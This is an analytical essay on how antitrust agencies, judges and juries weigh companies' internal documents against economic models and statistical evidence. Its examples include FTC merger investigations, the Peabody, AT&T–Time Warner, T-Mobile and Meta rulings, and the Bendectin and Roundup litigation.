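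Staff also checked what the documents meant. In Coate's overview, they start with an economic theory of how the merger could cause harm, then test it against documents, customers' views and past events in the market. A salesperson's boast that didn't fit the other evidence might never have been recorded as a hot document in the data. The documents in the 28 markets are probably the ones that deserved the most weight, so they are a poor sample for studying emails that misled people.

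The sample leaves out 46 investigations that staff closed after a quick look and 86 proposed mergers that companies withdrew during an investigation. If an alarming email is enough to keep an investigation open, staff would have closed many investigations of harmless mergers without such emails early, leaving them out of the sample. That would make the commission look more aggressive towards mergers without hot documents than it was, and so understate the documents' effect.

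The files contain almost no evidence from "cold" documents, which suggest that a merger would be harmless. Coate's overview mentions only one. Coate thought a company's study of a similar past deal could reasonably count as a cold document. Coate also pointed out that the sample was biased against finding such documents, since persuasive evidence of harmlessness may end a case at the quick-look stage.

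### The missing models

Testing the asymmetry would require data on how the commission responded to regressions or merger simulations as well as to emails. The published data include no measure of its response to statistical evidence, so a commissioner who relied heavily on an economist's model would look the same in the tables as one who never read it.

Formal models may not have been central to many cases. Truth on the Market's *Coate on Unilateral Effects at the FTC* (2008) summarises a study of the files in which two standard types of model each seemed potentially relevant in only about a dozen cases. In one type, companies set prices, and in the other, they choose how much to produce.

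Later research on the files did record natural experiments, a simpler kind of economic evidence. For example, prices might have fallen when a competitor entered the market, which suggests that they would rise again if a merger removed that competitor. Coate (2008), in *Alive and Kicking*, studied 75 investigations into whether a merger would help the remaining companies to coordinate their prices. Each case scored one point for hot documents, one for credible complaints and one for a natural experiment that supported the concern. The average score was 1.17 when the commission acted and 0.41 when it did not. Evidence of these kinds was therefore associated with action, but the combined score cannot show whether documents and economic studies carried different weight.

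Coate combined them because a manager who writes that buying a rival will allow higher prices may be remembering what happened the last time that rival cut its prices. The email would then informally summarize a natural experiment, and an economist with the company's sales data could check it. Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg (2009), however, considered documents and testimony inherently more subjective than economic models, because a model's assumptions are explicit and others can examine them.

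### What American agencies say about documents

The guidelines in force during most of these investigations contained little about evidence. According to *Alive and Kicking*, the 1992 version mentioned ordinary business documents in a footnote. Staff were looking for hot documents and checking them long before the agencies published detailed rules on how much weight to give them.

The 2023 guidelines are more specific. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's chapter on evidence, the agencies prefer records that predate any expectation of a merger review. The chapter also covers conflicts between what employees wrote and what they say later. If the chief executive testifies that the email to the board was only bluster, the agencies will typically give the email more weight, because the executive has an interest in the outcome.

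The agencies also give less weight to employees' predictions, even those written in the normal course of business, when the companies use them to calm concerns about competition. An email in which an employee wrote "this deal won't let us raise prices" therefore counts for less than one in which an employee wrote the opposite, although both predate the dispute. As with missing emails, the lower weight makes most sense for companies whose lawyers have trained their staff, but the guidelines apply it to every company.

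The U.S. Department of Justice accepts an imperfect economic model if it helps to show how the merger would change the companies' incentives. The agencies also recognize that poor data sometimes make modelling impossible. When a merger has already happened, they give "substantial weight" to price increases that followed it, a phrase the chapter doesn't use for hot documents or models.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

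*Requests for Information in Merger Cases* (Dewispelaere, 2020) explains that when companies notify the European Commission of a merger, their filing must include board presentations, surveys and reports that discuss the deal or the market. The Commission can then ask for more documents.

Financier Worldwide's *The role of contemporaneous documents in EC Competition Law* (2018) described a growing reliance on internal documents in merger reviews and other competition investigations. The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority was moving in a similar direction, and in spring 2018 it consulted on draft guidance about its requests for documents.

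Lawyers who represent merging companies have questioned whether the European Commission's focus on internal documents improves its decisions. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Quality of evidence in complex merger cases* (2012) reported a common complaint that the Commission decides what it wants to prove and then looks for quotations to support it. Kuhn's *EC focus on internal documents* argued that the demands for documents were excessive and that it was debatable whether they improved decisions. Both criticisms come from people whose clients pay for the file searches, but the first describes the same selection problem that makes one email among a million files weak evidence.

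The European Commission's use of economics grew over the same decades. Bernhardt and Dewenter's *The Impact of the More Economic Approach on EU Merger Decisions* analysed the text of 6,245 decisions from 1990 to 2019 and found that economic terms became more common. This doesn't show that models gained influence at the expense of documents, because a decision can mention a model many times and still rest on other evidence.

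In 2026 the European Commission published draft merger guidelines to replace its existing ones. Its *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines* called this the most significant reform of EU merger control in two decades. Gleiss Lutz's *Draft new EU merger guidelines* notes that the draft includes, for the first time, a chapter on evidence, which discusses internal documents. Consultation closed on 26 June, and Greenberg Traurig, in *European Commission publishes draft revised merger guidelines*, expected a final version in the last quarter of the year.

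In Greenberg Traurig's reading, internal documents may support a merger as well as undermine it. This sounds more even-handed than the American rule on reassuring predictions. Noerr's *Draft EU merger guidelines* adds that the Commission will examine board materials and the financial models that companies build when planning a deal. These models are calculations, but they are also company documents that usually predate the review, so they may be harder to dismiss than a simulation by an economist hired for the case.

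The draft does not specify how much weight an email should get relative to such a calculation. Quinn Emanuel, another law firm, points out that the Commission keeps its discretion to give some evidence more weight than the rest.

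## Merger and monopoly rulings

Judges publish opinions explaining which evidence they say they relied on, while the memos in which agency staff weigh the evidence usually stay private. In recent American merger and monopoly cases, judges have sometimes set economic models aside, but they have not always favored simpler evidence, and some of that simpler evidence was not documentary.

### The Peabody coal case

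In 2020, the Federal Trade Commission asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri to stop two coal companies, Peabody Energy and Arch, from combining their mines in the southern Powder River Basin in Wyoming. The court did so in *Federal Trade Commission v. Peabody Energy Corporation et al* (2020). Judge Sarah Pitlyk gave the government's model more credit than Peruzzi's work suggests. That work uses the ruling as its main example of neutralisation, on the reading that Pitlyk declined to choose between the experts and relied on the concentration index instead.

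Pitlyk first had to define the market. The companies wanted it to include natural gas and renewables, while the commission proposed a market for coal from the basin alone. The commission's economist, Nicholas Hill, tested whether a company that owned all of that coal could profitably raise its price by 5%. Hill used real-world data to estimate how much less coal customers would buy, and found that the increase would be profitable despite the lost sales. Pitlyk accepted the narrow market, partly because of this analysis and partly because customers had designed their power plants to burn that coal. One utility estimated that converting a single plant to gas would cost more than $100 million.

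Hill calculated that Peabody and Arch together had 68% of this market and that combining them would raise the HHI by 2,258 points, from 2,707 to 4,965. The 2*ab* shortcut gives nearly the same increase. Peabody sold 108 million tons in 2019 and Arch about 75 million, giving them shares of roughly 40% and 28%, and 2 × 40 × 28 is 2,240. The guidelines then in force presumed harm from a rise of more than 200 points in a highly concentrated market. The companies' experts did not dispute Hill's arithmetic, and Peabody's own documents gave similar shares.

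The index was simple, but its value depended on how the market was defined, and a statistical estimate of demand had helped to define it. If the market had included gas and renewables, the companies' shares would have been much smaller.

Pitlyk also relied on company statements and customers' testimony. Peabody's chief executive had told investors that the company was putting "value over volume" and would cut production at its largest mine because the margins were too low. Pitlyk cited such statements in rejecting the companies' argument that they had no incentive to raise prices. A federal tax on coal had gone up at the start of 2020, and five customers testified that they had not used less coal in response. Hill had not studied the tax systematically, but Pitlyk accepted the testimony because the companies offered nothing to contradict it.

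Hill's merger simulation used a Cournot model, in which each company chooses how much to produce and the price depends on total output. When the owner of one mine produces less, the price of coal rises and rivals share the benefit. An owner of two large mines keeps more of that benefit, so it has more reason to cut production.

In its standard form, the model is closely related to the HHI:

average markup = HHI ÷ (10,000 × *ε*).

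Here the markup is the fraction of the price above the cost of producing one more ton, averaged across companies and weighted by market share. *ε* is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If *ε* were 1, an HHI of 2,707 would imply an average markup of about 27% of the price. The model adds information about customers and costs that the HHI lacks, but the two are not independent evidence.

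Hill made some assumptions that favoured the companies. Hill assumed that they would achieve the 5.5% cost savings they claimed and pass these on to customers, along with a promised discount of 15 cents a ton. The model still predicted that the deal would cost customers almost $1.7 billion between 2021 and 2030 if demand for coal held steady, and over $1 billion if demand declined.

The companies objected that the model ignored plant closures and the growth of renewables. Judge Pitlyk answered that Hill had used Peabody's own forecasts, which allowed for competition from other fuels, and had found substantial harm under every rate of decline he tried. She concluded that the analysis "stands up to Defendants' critiques".

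Soon afterwards, Pitlyk wrote the line that Peruzzi quotes, that the court "need not decisively sift through various models and theories". The words come from an earlier merger case, *Tronox*, and they suited this hearing because the commission was asking only for a preliminary injunction, so it had to raise serious questions rather than settle them. The in-house trial, which might have examined the models more closely, was due to start in December 2020 but never took place. The companies' lawyer had told Pitlyk that they would abandon the deal if they lost at this hearing, and Bates White's *FTC v Peabody Energy*, a page from Hill's consulting firm, reports that they did.

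Hill's model may still have been irrelevant in Peruzzi's sense, because the index alone could have convinced Pitlyk. But the experts' disagreement did not lead Pitlyk to discard the model. The index mattered most because merger law starts with it, and a hot document did not decide the case.

### A bargaining model defeated by a regression

Judge Richard Leon rejected a model much more firmly in 2018. The Justice Department had sued to stop AT&T, the owner of the satellite television service DirecTV, from buying Time Warner, which owned many popular channels. *The Future of Economics in Merger Trials* (Hatzitaskos, Meyer and Nevo, 2021) explains the theory behind the case. If a rival distributor failed to agree a price for Time Warner's channels, it would lose them, and some of its customers would move to DirecTV. After the merger, AT&T would gain from those moves, so it could hold out for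 a higher price.

A bargaining model can turn this theory into a prediction, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 30,000 of a cable company's million subscribers would switch to DirecTV if the channels disappeared, and DirecTV earns $30 a month from each subscriber. Before the merger, Time Warner would get none of that money if talks failed, but afterwards its owner would receive $900,000 a month. If the two sides split the gains from an agreement equally, the cable company's bill rises by half of that, $450,000 a month, or 45 cents per subscriber.

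The predicted increase depends on the model's inputs, and is 15 cents if 10,000 subscribers would switch instead of 30,000. At the trial, one expert for the companies undercut some of the inputs to the government's model. Another presented a regression that found no adverse effect on prices from a similar merger, between Comcast and NBC Universal in 2011. The government's economist, Carl Shapiro, did not rebut either of them. However, the Justice Department had made Comcast accept arbitration, so the regression was a good guide to AT&T's merger only if AT&T's similar promises to distributors would work as well.

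Leon compared Shapiro's model to a Rube Goldberg contraption, a machine that does something simple in an absurdly complicated way. The remark suggests that complexity counted against the model. But Leon also relied on testimony from executives and on the companies' regression, which few judges could have checked themselves. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2019, noting that Leon had accepted the theory behind the model and rejected only its predictions for this merger. Hatzitaskos and colleagues see the ruling as a choice between the two sides' economics, and Leon's use of the regression supports that view.

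### Executives instead of an index

The clearest case of opposing models neutralising each other is Judge Victor Marrero's 2020 ruling on the merger of the mobile phone companies T-Mobile and Sprint, which a group of states had sued to stop. Marrero called the experts' forecasts "competing crystal balls" and wrote that the models "essentially canceled each other out". According to Rafkin and Kuykendall (2021), in *Antitrust Cancel Culture*, he favoured documents and the testimony of fact witnesses, who describe events or plans rather than give expert opinions.

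The index did not decide this case either, contrary to what Peruzzi's theory would lead one to expect. Marrero accepted the states' definition of the market but found that the presumption against mergers in concentrated markets was not enough to block the deal. Executives and engineers called by T-Mobile's side testified that a combined network would have more capacity and lower costs. Executives from Dish, which was acquiring some of the merging companies' assets, described their plans to enter the market.

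This testimony was easier to follow than a model, but the witnesses had an interest in the outcome, which is why the federal agencies distrust such statements. Marrero's ruling therefore suggests that a court can rely on simple evidence when opposing models cancel each other out, even if that evidence is less trustworthy than an old email.

Hatzitaskos and colleagues offer another explanation, that the states' economic evidence was thin. The states' economist did not account for the extra network capacity when calculating how much the merger would raise prices. The companies also needed an economist to estimate cost savings from their engineers' testimony, so the simple story Marrero accepted rested partly on economic analysis.

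### Models that agree with the documents

Courts have given models more weight when they matched the other evidence. In 2022, a court blocked Penguin Random House's purchase of Simon & Schuster, a rival book publisher. Peruzzi quotes the court's view that the government's models were imprecise but generally corroborated other evidence that payments to authors would fall. In *Tronox*, a 2018 case about a white pigment, the court preferred the government economist's conclusions because they fitted the "business realities" of the industry, even though some criticisms of the models were valid.

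A model is more credible when independent evidence supports its conclusion. But if a judge accepts models only when they agree with the documents, the judge can never use a model to find that the documents are misleading.

In a 2017 case about two health insurers, Anthem and Cigna, both sides analysed the companies' bidding records to see how closely they competed, and the results conflicted. The court turned to internal messages, which showed Anthem competing aggressively with Cigna. Rafkin and Kuykendall write that a systematic analysis of bids should in theory be better evidence than anecdotes, but that judges tended to favour the anecdotes.

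Judges sometimes had good reason to discount statistical evidence. In a 2009 case, the bidding data covered less than 5% of the bidding events in the previous four years. Judges have also relied heavily on better data. In a case about the insurers Aetna and Humana, the court called data on customers who switched plans "the most persuasive evidence" for the government's definition of the market.

In *Bazaarvoice*, the court accepted an analysis of emails in which salespeople had described how they won their deals. The government's economist treated these documents as data, which avoids judging a company by its single most alarming email.

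### FTC v. Meta

Statistical evidence had a notable success in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The commission argued that Meta had illegally kept a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, and included only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Meta argued that the market also included TikTok and YouTube. Chief Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025, after a trial of more than six weeks.

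For Boasberg, the "single best evidence" of which apps people see as alternatives was an experiment by the economist John List, one of Meta's experts. List recruited 6,000 people and recorded how long they spent on each app on their phones for four weeks. He then randomly assigned some of them to receive $4 for every hour by which they reduced their use of Facebook or Instagram, while the others received a fixed weekly payment. Over the next four weeks, the people paid to cut back reduced their time on the app by about two-thirds.

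List then looked at where the time went. YouTube received more of it than any other app, but people already spent a lot of time on YouTube and might have watched more of it whatever they gave up. To allow for this, List divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of people's time before the experiment. An app that had 10% of people's time and received 20% of the freed time would score 2. A score well above 1 suggests that people see the app as a particularly good replacement.

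| App that received the time | Score when people cut Facebook | Score when people cut Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Snapchat, which the commission considered Meta's closest competitor, scored lower than TikTok and YouTube in both groups.

Four natural experiments pointed in the same direction:

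- **YouTube outage, 2018:** YouTube went down for 90 minutes, and time on Facebook rose by 7%.
- **Indian ban on TikTok, 2020:** Nine months later, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram. List compared India with a weighted average of other countries whose earlier usage had followed a similar pattern. There, Facebook use had not changed and Instagram use had risen by about 25%.
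- **Meta outage, 2021:** Meta's apps went down for several hours. TikTok gained the most time, followed by YouTube. Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok.
- **American TikTok shutdown, 2025:** TikTok went offline for about half a day. Americans spent 58% or 72% more time on Instagram, depending on the measure, and 10% or 12% more on Facebook.

### Why the experiments persuaded the judge

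Boasberg repeatedly stressed that the results were consistent. An error in List's experiment would not explain why people moved to Instagram when TikTok went offline. Some of the figures also came from sources other than Meta's experts, such as YouTube's own analysis of the TikTok shutdown.

Boasberg noted that the commission had offered no empirical evidence on which apps people would substitute for Meta's. In AT&T's case, both sides had presented econometric evidence, but here the commission answered Meta's experiments only with criticism, surveys and descriptions of the apps.

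One of the commission's criticisms concerned the "Cellophane fallacy". A monopolist raises its price until customers begin to look elsewhere, so a study at that price may find many substitutes that few people would have chosen at a competitive price. Because Facebook is free, the commission argued instead that Meta had made its apps worse by adding too many advertisements. Boasberg thought advertisements mattered too little to distort the results. People who saw none spent only 7% more time on Facebook, whereas Meta estimated that users who downloaded TikTok spent 17–26% less. The fallacy also could not explain why people moved to Facebook and Instagram when TikTok was unavailable.

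The legal test was whether a company that controlled the proposed market could profitably make its apps slightly worse, by about 5%. But an outage removes an app completely, and List's payments were large enough to cut use by two-thirds. Judge Boasberg acknowledged that nobody had measured the effect of a 5% change, so he relied partly on evidence of what Meta had done, including spending around $4 billion in a year on Reels, its short-video feature, to compete with TikTok.

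The ruling counts against the idea that judges always prefer documents to statistics. It is weaker evidence of how they treat complex analysis, because most of the results were easy to understand. For example, a reader doesn't need to know how economists estimate demand to see that people who open Instagram when TikTok goes down are using one as a substitute for the other.

Boasberg then used market shares to decide whether Meta had a monopoly. Meta had about 30% of the time people spent on all these apps, which he found too low. Without YouTube, its share was 54% according to the commission's own expert, which Boasberg also found too low. As in Peabody, a simple share was decisive only after statistical evidence had helped to define the market.

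### Old documents about a new market

The commission's economic expert, Scott Hemphill, had written before joining the case that there was "abundant evidence of anticompetitive intent" behind Meta's acquisitions. Judge Boasberg never weighed that evidence, because once he decided that Meta had no monopoly, its reasons for buying Instagram no longer mattered. The ruling therefore doesn't show how a judge would choose between a statistical experiment and a hot document about a company's motives.

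The commission sued under a statute that lets a court stop a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Boasberg read this to mean that he could rule against Meta only if it had monopoly power at the time of the ruling. *Musings on Meta*, by the law firm Steptoe, calls this reading key to the result. Boasberg accepted that apps for keeping up with friends might have been a separate market when Meta bought Instagram in 2012, or even when the commission sued in 2020. Documents from 2012 would have been much more relevant if the legal question had been about that year.

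Boasberg called much of the commission's evidence on surveys and social norms outdated, citing items from 2006 to August 2018. Since then, TikTok had grown to more than 170 million American users, and Facebook and Instagram had filled up with videos from strangers. By January 2025, friends' content accounted for only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram. Even a memo written honestly and accurately in 2012 could be a poor guide to the market in 2025.

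Boasberg accepted an email thread from October 2018 about the YouTube outage, so age was not the only problem with the commission's evidence. The thread recorded what users had done, while the commission's surveys relied on what users said about themselves, and their answers were mixed. In one survey, 51% of respondents said they used TikTok to watch videos posted by their friends. The commission's expert on social norms, Clifford Lampe, also conceded that he had not studied whether the apps competed.

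Meta's own tests gave Boasberg another reason to distrust what people said they wanted. Users told Meta they wanted more content from their friends, but when Facebook showed some people 20% more of it and others 20% less, the time they spent on the app barely changed. Instagram introduced Reels to most users and withheld it from a control group, and those with Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app.

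Meta's executives testified that TikTok was a serious competitor, but Boasberg found some internal documents to the same effect "more persuasive" because Meta had created them outside litigation. In a 2020 email, an employee called TikTok "a much bigger threat to our entire family of apps". However, some other documents he cited date from after the commission sued, when Meta knew that having strong competitors would help its case. The billions that Meta spent on Reels are better evidence, because a company is unlikely to spend that much just to influence a judge.

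### Objections to the Meta ruling

The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate monopolies, called the decision "colossally wrong". In *Judge Boasberg's Meta Decision Highlights a Judiciary Unwilling to Enforce the Law* (2025), the group's director, Nidhi Hegde, accused Boasberg of deliberately ignoring overwhelming evidence. The accusation is hard to reconcile with his 89-page opinion, which answers the commission's arguments about the market in detail. It applies better to the evidence on Meta's motives, which Boasberg didn't consider, though his reading of the law didn't require him to.

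At trial, the commission made the more specific objection that Meta might compete with TikTok for people who want videos while remaining the only real choice for people who want to see their friends' posts. Similarly, if the only supermarket in a town starts selling pet food, it begins to compete with pet shops, but people still have nowhere else to buy groceries.

Boasberg replied that people had started leaving Facebook and Instagram for TikTok before Meta introduced Reels, so they must have been giving up the older features. When Instagram added Reels, its users also spent less time on the main feed. This shows that the two kinds of content compete for people's time, but it doesn't prove that TikTok can replace Facebook for someone who mainly wants news of friends. The commission argued that Meta exploited such users by showing them more advertisements, but Boasberg found no consistent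 link between the amount of friends' content in a part of Facebook and the number of advertisements there.

Hemphill's role may also have weakened the commission's case. Before the commission hired him, he had urged it to investigate Meta and advised it on whom to question. Boasberg doubted that Hemphill had weighed the evidence objectively, and wrote that it was almost as if one of the commission's lawyers had testified. But he said he rejected Hemphill's opinions on their merits, not because of these doubts. List also worked for one side, but a randomised experiment leaves less room for opinion, and other people's data supported his results.

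### Do opposing experts cancel out?

Several prominent antitrust lawyers believe that opposing economists in merger trials usually cancel each other out. Rafkin and Kuykendall, also antitrust lawyers, tested this by reading the trial courts' opinions in 18 government merger challenges decided from 2007 to 2020. They excluded one case that depended on a single factual question and did not require economic analysis. In the other 17, only the T-Mobile judge declared that the experts had cancelled each other out.

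They also rated how much each judge had relied on economic experts. The government won seven of the nine cases with high reliance, four of the six with medium reliance, and neither of the two with low reliance. It also lost the case that they set aside.

The government's record is weak evidence that reliance on economists affects who wins. The government won 11 of the 18 cases overall, so if reliance had nothing to do with the outcome, the government would still win at least seven of the nine high-reliance cases about 17% of the time. Judges may also write more about an economist's work when it supports a conclusion they have already reached.

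The count doesn't fit Kanter's remark that courts usually reject both sides' models, but it doesn't directly test that remark either. Rafkin and Kuykendall counted a judge as relying on economic evidence even when a party lost because the judge rejected its expert, since a judge can take a model seriously and still reject it.

Rafkin and Kuykendall rated Peabody as a case of high reliance on economists, while Peruzzi considers the models in that case irrelevant. Peruzzi emphasises that Judge Pitlyk refused to sift the models, but the judge also relied on Hill to define the market, calculate the shares and predict the harm. The right label depends partly on whether one counts all of an expert's work or only the simulation. Rafkin and Kuykendall, both lawyers, also had connections to some of the cases they rated. For example, Rafkin had represented a witness in Peabody.

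Rafkin and Kuykendall found that experts rarely cancel each other out, but still concluded that documents and fact witnesses tend to matter more than economists do. No judge in their sample decided a case on economics alone or held that economics outweighed everything else. This supports the first part of the asymmetry, that documents get more weight. But they rated only how much judges relied on economists and had no equivalent rating for documents. They also didn't measure whether the documents deserved the extra weight.

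Hatzitaskos and two colleagues looked at five cases that the government lost between 2018 and 2020. In four of them, the judge criticised or rejected the government's economic evidence. Some people concluded that judges were asking too much of economists, and others that judges were paying too little attention to economics and believing executives' promises. Hatzitaskos and colleagues thought the cases were too different from one another to show a general decline. The government had won consistently for several years before these losses, often with the same experts and arguments. All three have worked on some of the cases, and two are economists, so they have a professional interest in the continued use of economic testimony.

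One of the five cases shows that a judge can discount a model without distrusting statistics. The Federal Trade Commission tried to block a merger between two makers of hydrogen peroxide, using a market definition that included several grades of the chemical. The judge used evidence from both sides' economists to assess that definition and rejected it. The judge then gave little weight to the models of price increases because they were based on the rejected market, even though they might have been accurate for it.

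### Why opinions may not give the real reasons

Judges leave some things out of their opinions on purpose, and they may not always know what persuaded them. In the Meta case, Boasberg discussed the credibility of only one witness but acknowledged that his views of the others had inevitably affected his findings. The public versions of the Meta and Peabody opinions also have passages blacked out to protect confidential information. Some describe internal documents or customers' testimony, so outsiders can't see everything the judges cited.

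The order in which an opinion discusses evidence can also mislead readers about what persuaded the judge. Under American merger law, judges define the market, measure concentration and then consider whether the companies have rebutted the presumption of harm. A judge following these steps will discuss the concentration index before the merger simulation, whichever was more convincing. A judge who found an email decisive would still have to fit it into the same structure.

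The result of a merger case doesn't always show whose evidence the judge believed, because legal rules can also decide it. In a 2020 case, the judge found that a merger would give Sabre, a company that handles airline bookings, an incentive to raise prices. The judge also found that several defence witnesses lacked credibility, and was more persuaded by the government on several points. But Sabre won, partly because the judge thought a Supreme Court decision prevented the two merging companies from counting as competitors.

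### Why the cases that reach trial are unusual

Companies often settle with the agency or drop the merger when the evidence against them is strong, and agencies rarely sue when it is weak. Trials are therefore more likely when the evidence is mixed or the two sides disagree about how a judge will interpret it.

Suppose companies propose 100 mergers. In 60 of them, the documents and the economic analysis both point to harm, and the companies give up or settle. In another 30, both suggest the merger is harmless, and the agency allows it. Only the other 10, in which the documents and the analysis conflict, go to trial. Someone who read the 10 opinions would think that documents and analysis always disagree, although they agreed in 90 of the 100 mergers.

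This selection could make documents seem more or less influential than they are. If agencies sue mainly when they have damaging emails, most successful cases will contain such emails, even if judges pay them little attention. If companies with very damaging emails nearly always settle, judges will see the more ambiguous emails and will seem less impressed by documents than they would be by the strongest examples.

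## Jury trials that set company documents beside epidemiology

In a merger case, company emails and economic models both bear on whether prices will rise, but lawsuits over drugs and chemicals involve at least two separate questions. The plaintiff must show that the product caused an injury, and much of the evidence on causation comes from epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. For some claims, the plaintiff must also show that the company behaved badly, for example by hiding a risk. Internal documents are often the best evidence of what a company knew and intended, so jurors are right to rely on them for that purpose, but it would be a mistake to treat bad conduct as proof that the product caused the injury.

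A company's bad conduct can be weak evidence that its product causes harm. Suppose 60% of companies with harmful products pressure regulators, and 50% of those with safe products do the same. A memo showing such pressure would have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, raising the probability that the product is harmful from 50% to about 55%. A hidden record of animal tests could have a much higher ratio, because it contains a test result as well as evidence of bad faith.

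### The Bendectin trial on causation alone

An estimated 33 million pregnant women took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, between 1956 and 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bendectin Held Not Cause of Birth Defects*. Its manufacturer, Merrell Dow, then withdrew it while facing many lawsuits from parents who claimed it had caused their children's birth defects. But some children are born with the same defects even though their mothers took no drugs, so a single case is weak evidence that Bendectin was responsible. Epidemiologists compare how often the defects occur among the children of users and non-users.

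Carl Rubin, a federal judge in Ohio, combined more than 800 of these cases. He had already chosen a jury in June 1984 when Merrell Dow offered $120 million to settle every current and future claim. According to *In Re Richardson-Merrell, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio, 1985), an appeals court ruled that Rubin had no power to approve the settlement, and a trial began with a new jury in February 1985.

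Rubin divided the trial into stages. The jury would first decide whether Bendectin caused birth defects at prescribed doses, and would consider Merrell Dow's conduct only if the answer was yes. After 22 days of trial, the jury answered no, which decided all the cases in the company's favor.

Rubin divided the trial partly to save time. The four Bendectin cases that courts had tried individually took an average of 38 days, and he calculated that 1,100 such trials would occupy 182 judges for a year. He also wanted to stop the plaintiffs from using a strong case about the company's negligence to support a weak one about causation. Engel (1988), in *In re Bendectin Litigation*, upheld the division on appeal and described what the jurors did and didn't hear.

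Jurors heard a detailed attack on the Bunde-Bowles study, which the company used to defend Bendectin. In that study, birth defects were 50% more common in the comparison group than among the children of Bendectin users. Dr. Done, an expert for the plaintiffs, testified that the records were poor, that some patients appeared in both groups, and that nobody could be sure the supposed users had taken the drug. Without the suspect data, Done said, the risk would be 30% higher for users.

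That figure would have justified answering yes to Rubin's question, but it would not by itself have shown that the drug probably caused any particular child's injury. If 100 children in a group would have had defects anyway and the drug raised the number to 130, the drug would be responsible for 30 of the 130 cases, or 23%.

The jurors did not hear the allegation that the Bunde-Bowles study was fraudulent. Rubin also excluded part of a letter in which Smithells, a researcher who had studied the drug, told Merrell Dow he hoped that publishing his study would save the company large sums in a California lawsuit. Rubin thought the letter showed a motive but not a flaw in the method. Engel agreed that the best way to discredit a study was to criticise its technical flaws, but conceded that a fraudulent motive might be more decisive.

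This reasoning would suit a reader who can check a study's methods. Mock jurors often miss serious design flaws, and someone who can't assess the methods has good reason to ask whether the researcher wanted a particular answer. Dr. Swan, another of the plaintiffs' experts, said the letter would lead her to discard the Smithells study for bias. The letter was therefore relevant to causation, but only because it affected how much to trust one study. If the other studies were sound, discarding this one would have made little difference.

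Rubin excluded other simple evidence as well. The jury didn't hear that the Food and Drug Administration had approved Bendectin, evidence that would have favoured the company. Rubin also kept children with visible deformities, and all plaintiffs under ten, out of the courtroom. They could follow the trial by video from another room, and used different elevators from the jurors. The plaintiffs argued that all this made the trial "sterile". Engel replied that Rubin had reminded the jurors that real people were involved on both sides.

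### Bendectin juries that heard about the company

Other Bendectin juries did hear about Merrell Dow's conduct. Jurors in the *Blum* case learned about an old study of pregnant rabbits, according to a press report republished by the plaintiffs' law firm Kline & Specter (1987). The company had reported malformations in six of 111 live fetuses. When the Food and Drug Administration audited the company's books in 1980, the agency found a second laboratory notebook in which the original observations showed 21.

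The notebook was evidence of concealment, but it was also relevant to causation because it raised the apparent rate of malformations from 5% to 19%. To judge how relevant, a juror would also need to know the rate in untreated rabbits and have some reason to think that the drug affects people in the same way. Rubin's rules did not entirely exclude this subject, since a witness at the 1985 trial criticised a 1963 rabbit study, apparently the same one.

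Some juries that heard about the company's conduct made large awards. The Pink Sheet's *Bendectin $95 Mil. Judgment Against Merrell Dow in D.C. Federal Court* reports a $95 million verdict that included punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a plaintiff. It also mentions an earlier Philadelphia jury award of $2 million in punitive damages. In *Richardson v. Richardson-Merrell, Inc*, Jackson (1986) overturned a $1.16 million verdict because no reasonable jury could have found causation on the evidence.

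Merrell Dow won most of its other trials too, so its 1985 win is weak evidence that dividing the trial changed the result, or that evidence of misconduct turned other juries against the company. In early 1987, a spokesman said that it had won all but six of 38 cases. The Pink Sheet gives the company's count as 13 wins in 17 trials. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but by either count the company won at least three-quarters of the time. The 1985 jurors also didn't see the injured children, so even a real difference might have had nothing to do with documents.

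The verdicts against Merrell Dow were probably mistaken about causation. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court case about Bendectin, an expert for the company said that none of more than 30 published studies had found that the drug caused birth defects. The plaintiffs relied on animal and test-tube studies, chemical comparisons and new analyses of the existing data. Schachtman Law's *The First Daubert Motion* (2026) notes that three federal appeals courts had already ruled against Bendectin plaintiffs. U.S. Courts' *Individual Characteristics of Mass Torts Congregations* counted about 30 trials on causation and only one plaintiff's verdict that had survived appeal.

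The mistakes could also have causes other than company documents. The law professor Joseph Sanders read the transcripts of six Bendectin trials to find out why verdicts departed from scientific opinion, and blamed the way trials present science. For example, if each side calls a few experts, jurors may think scientists are evenly divided when most of them agree, even if the jurors never see a company document.

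### Roundup

Plaintiffs in the litigation over the weedkiller Roundup claimed that its active ingredient, glyphosate, had given them non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. In 2018, a California state jury heard all the issues together and awarded Dewayne Johnson $289 million, which the judge later cut to $78.5 million. According to Courthouse News, Monsanto, the manufacturer, argued that inflammatory evidence had overwhelmed the science in that trial and asked a federal court to divide the next ones. A divided trial also ended in a verdict for the plaintiff.

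Much of the plaintiffs' case against Monsanto concerned the company's attempts to influence regulators and public opinion. In *Pretrial Order No. 61* (January 2019), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that this evidence was relevant to punitive damages and some questions of liability. But on whether glyphosate had caused a plaintiff's cancer, he called it "mostly a distraction, and a significant one at that".

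Chhabria was willing to admit some company documents in the first phase, when the jury would decide causation. Jurors might hear any evidence the plaintiffs had that Monsanto had manipulated the results of scientific studies, but evidence that it had manipulated an agency's decision or public opinion about those studies would have to wait. Bayes' rule suggests a similar distinction. If a company has altered a study's results, the study is weaker evidence that the product is safe, but lobbying an agency does not change the data. Rubin had been stricter in the Bendectin case, excluding testimony about fraud even when it concerned a study.

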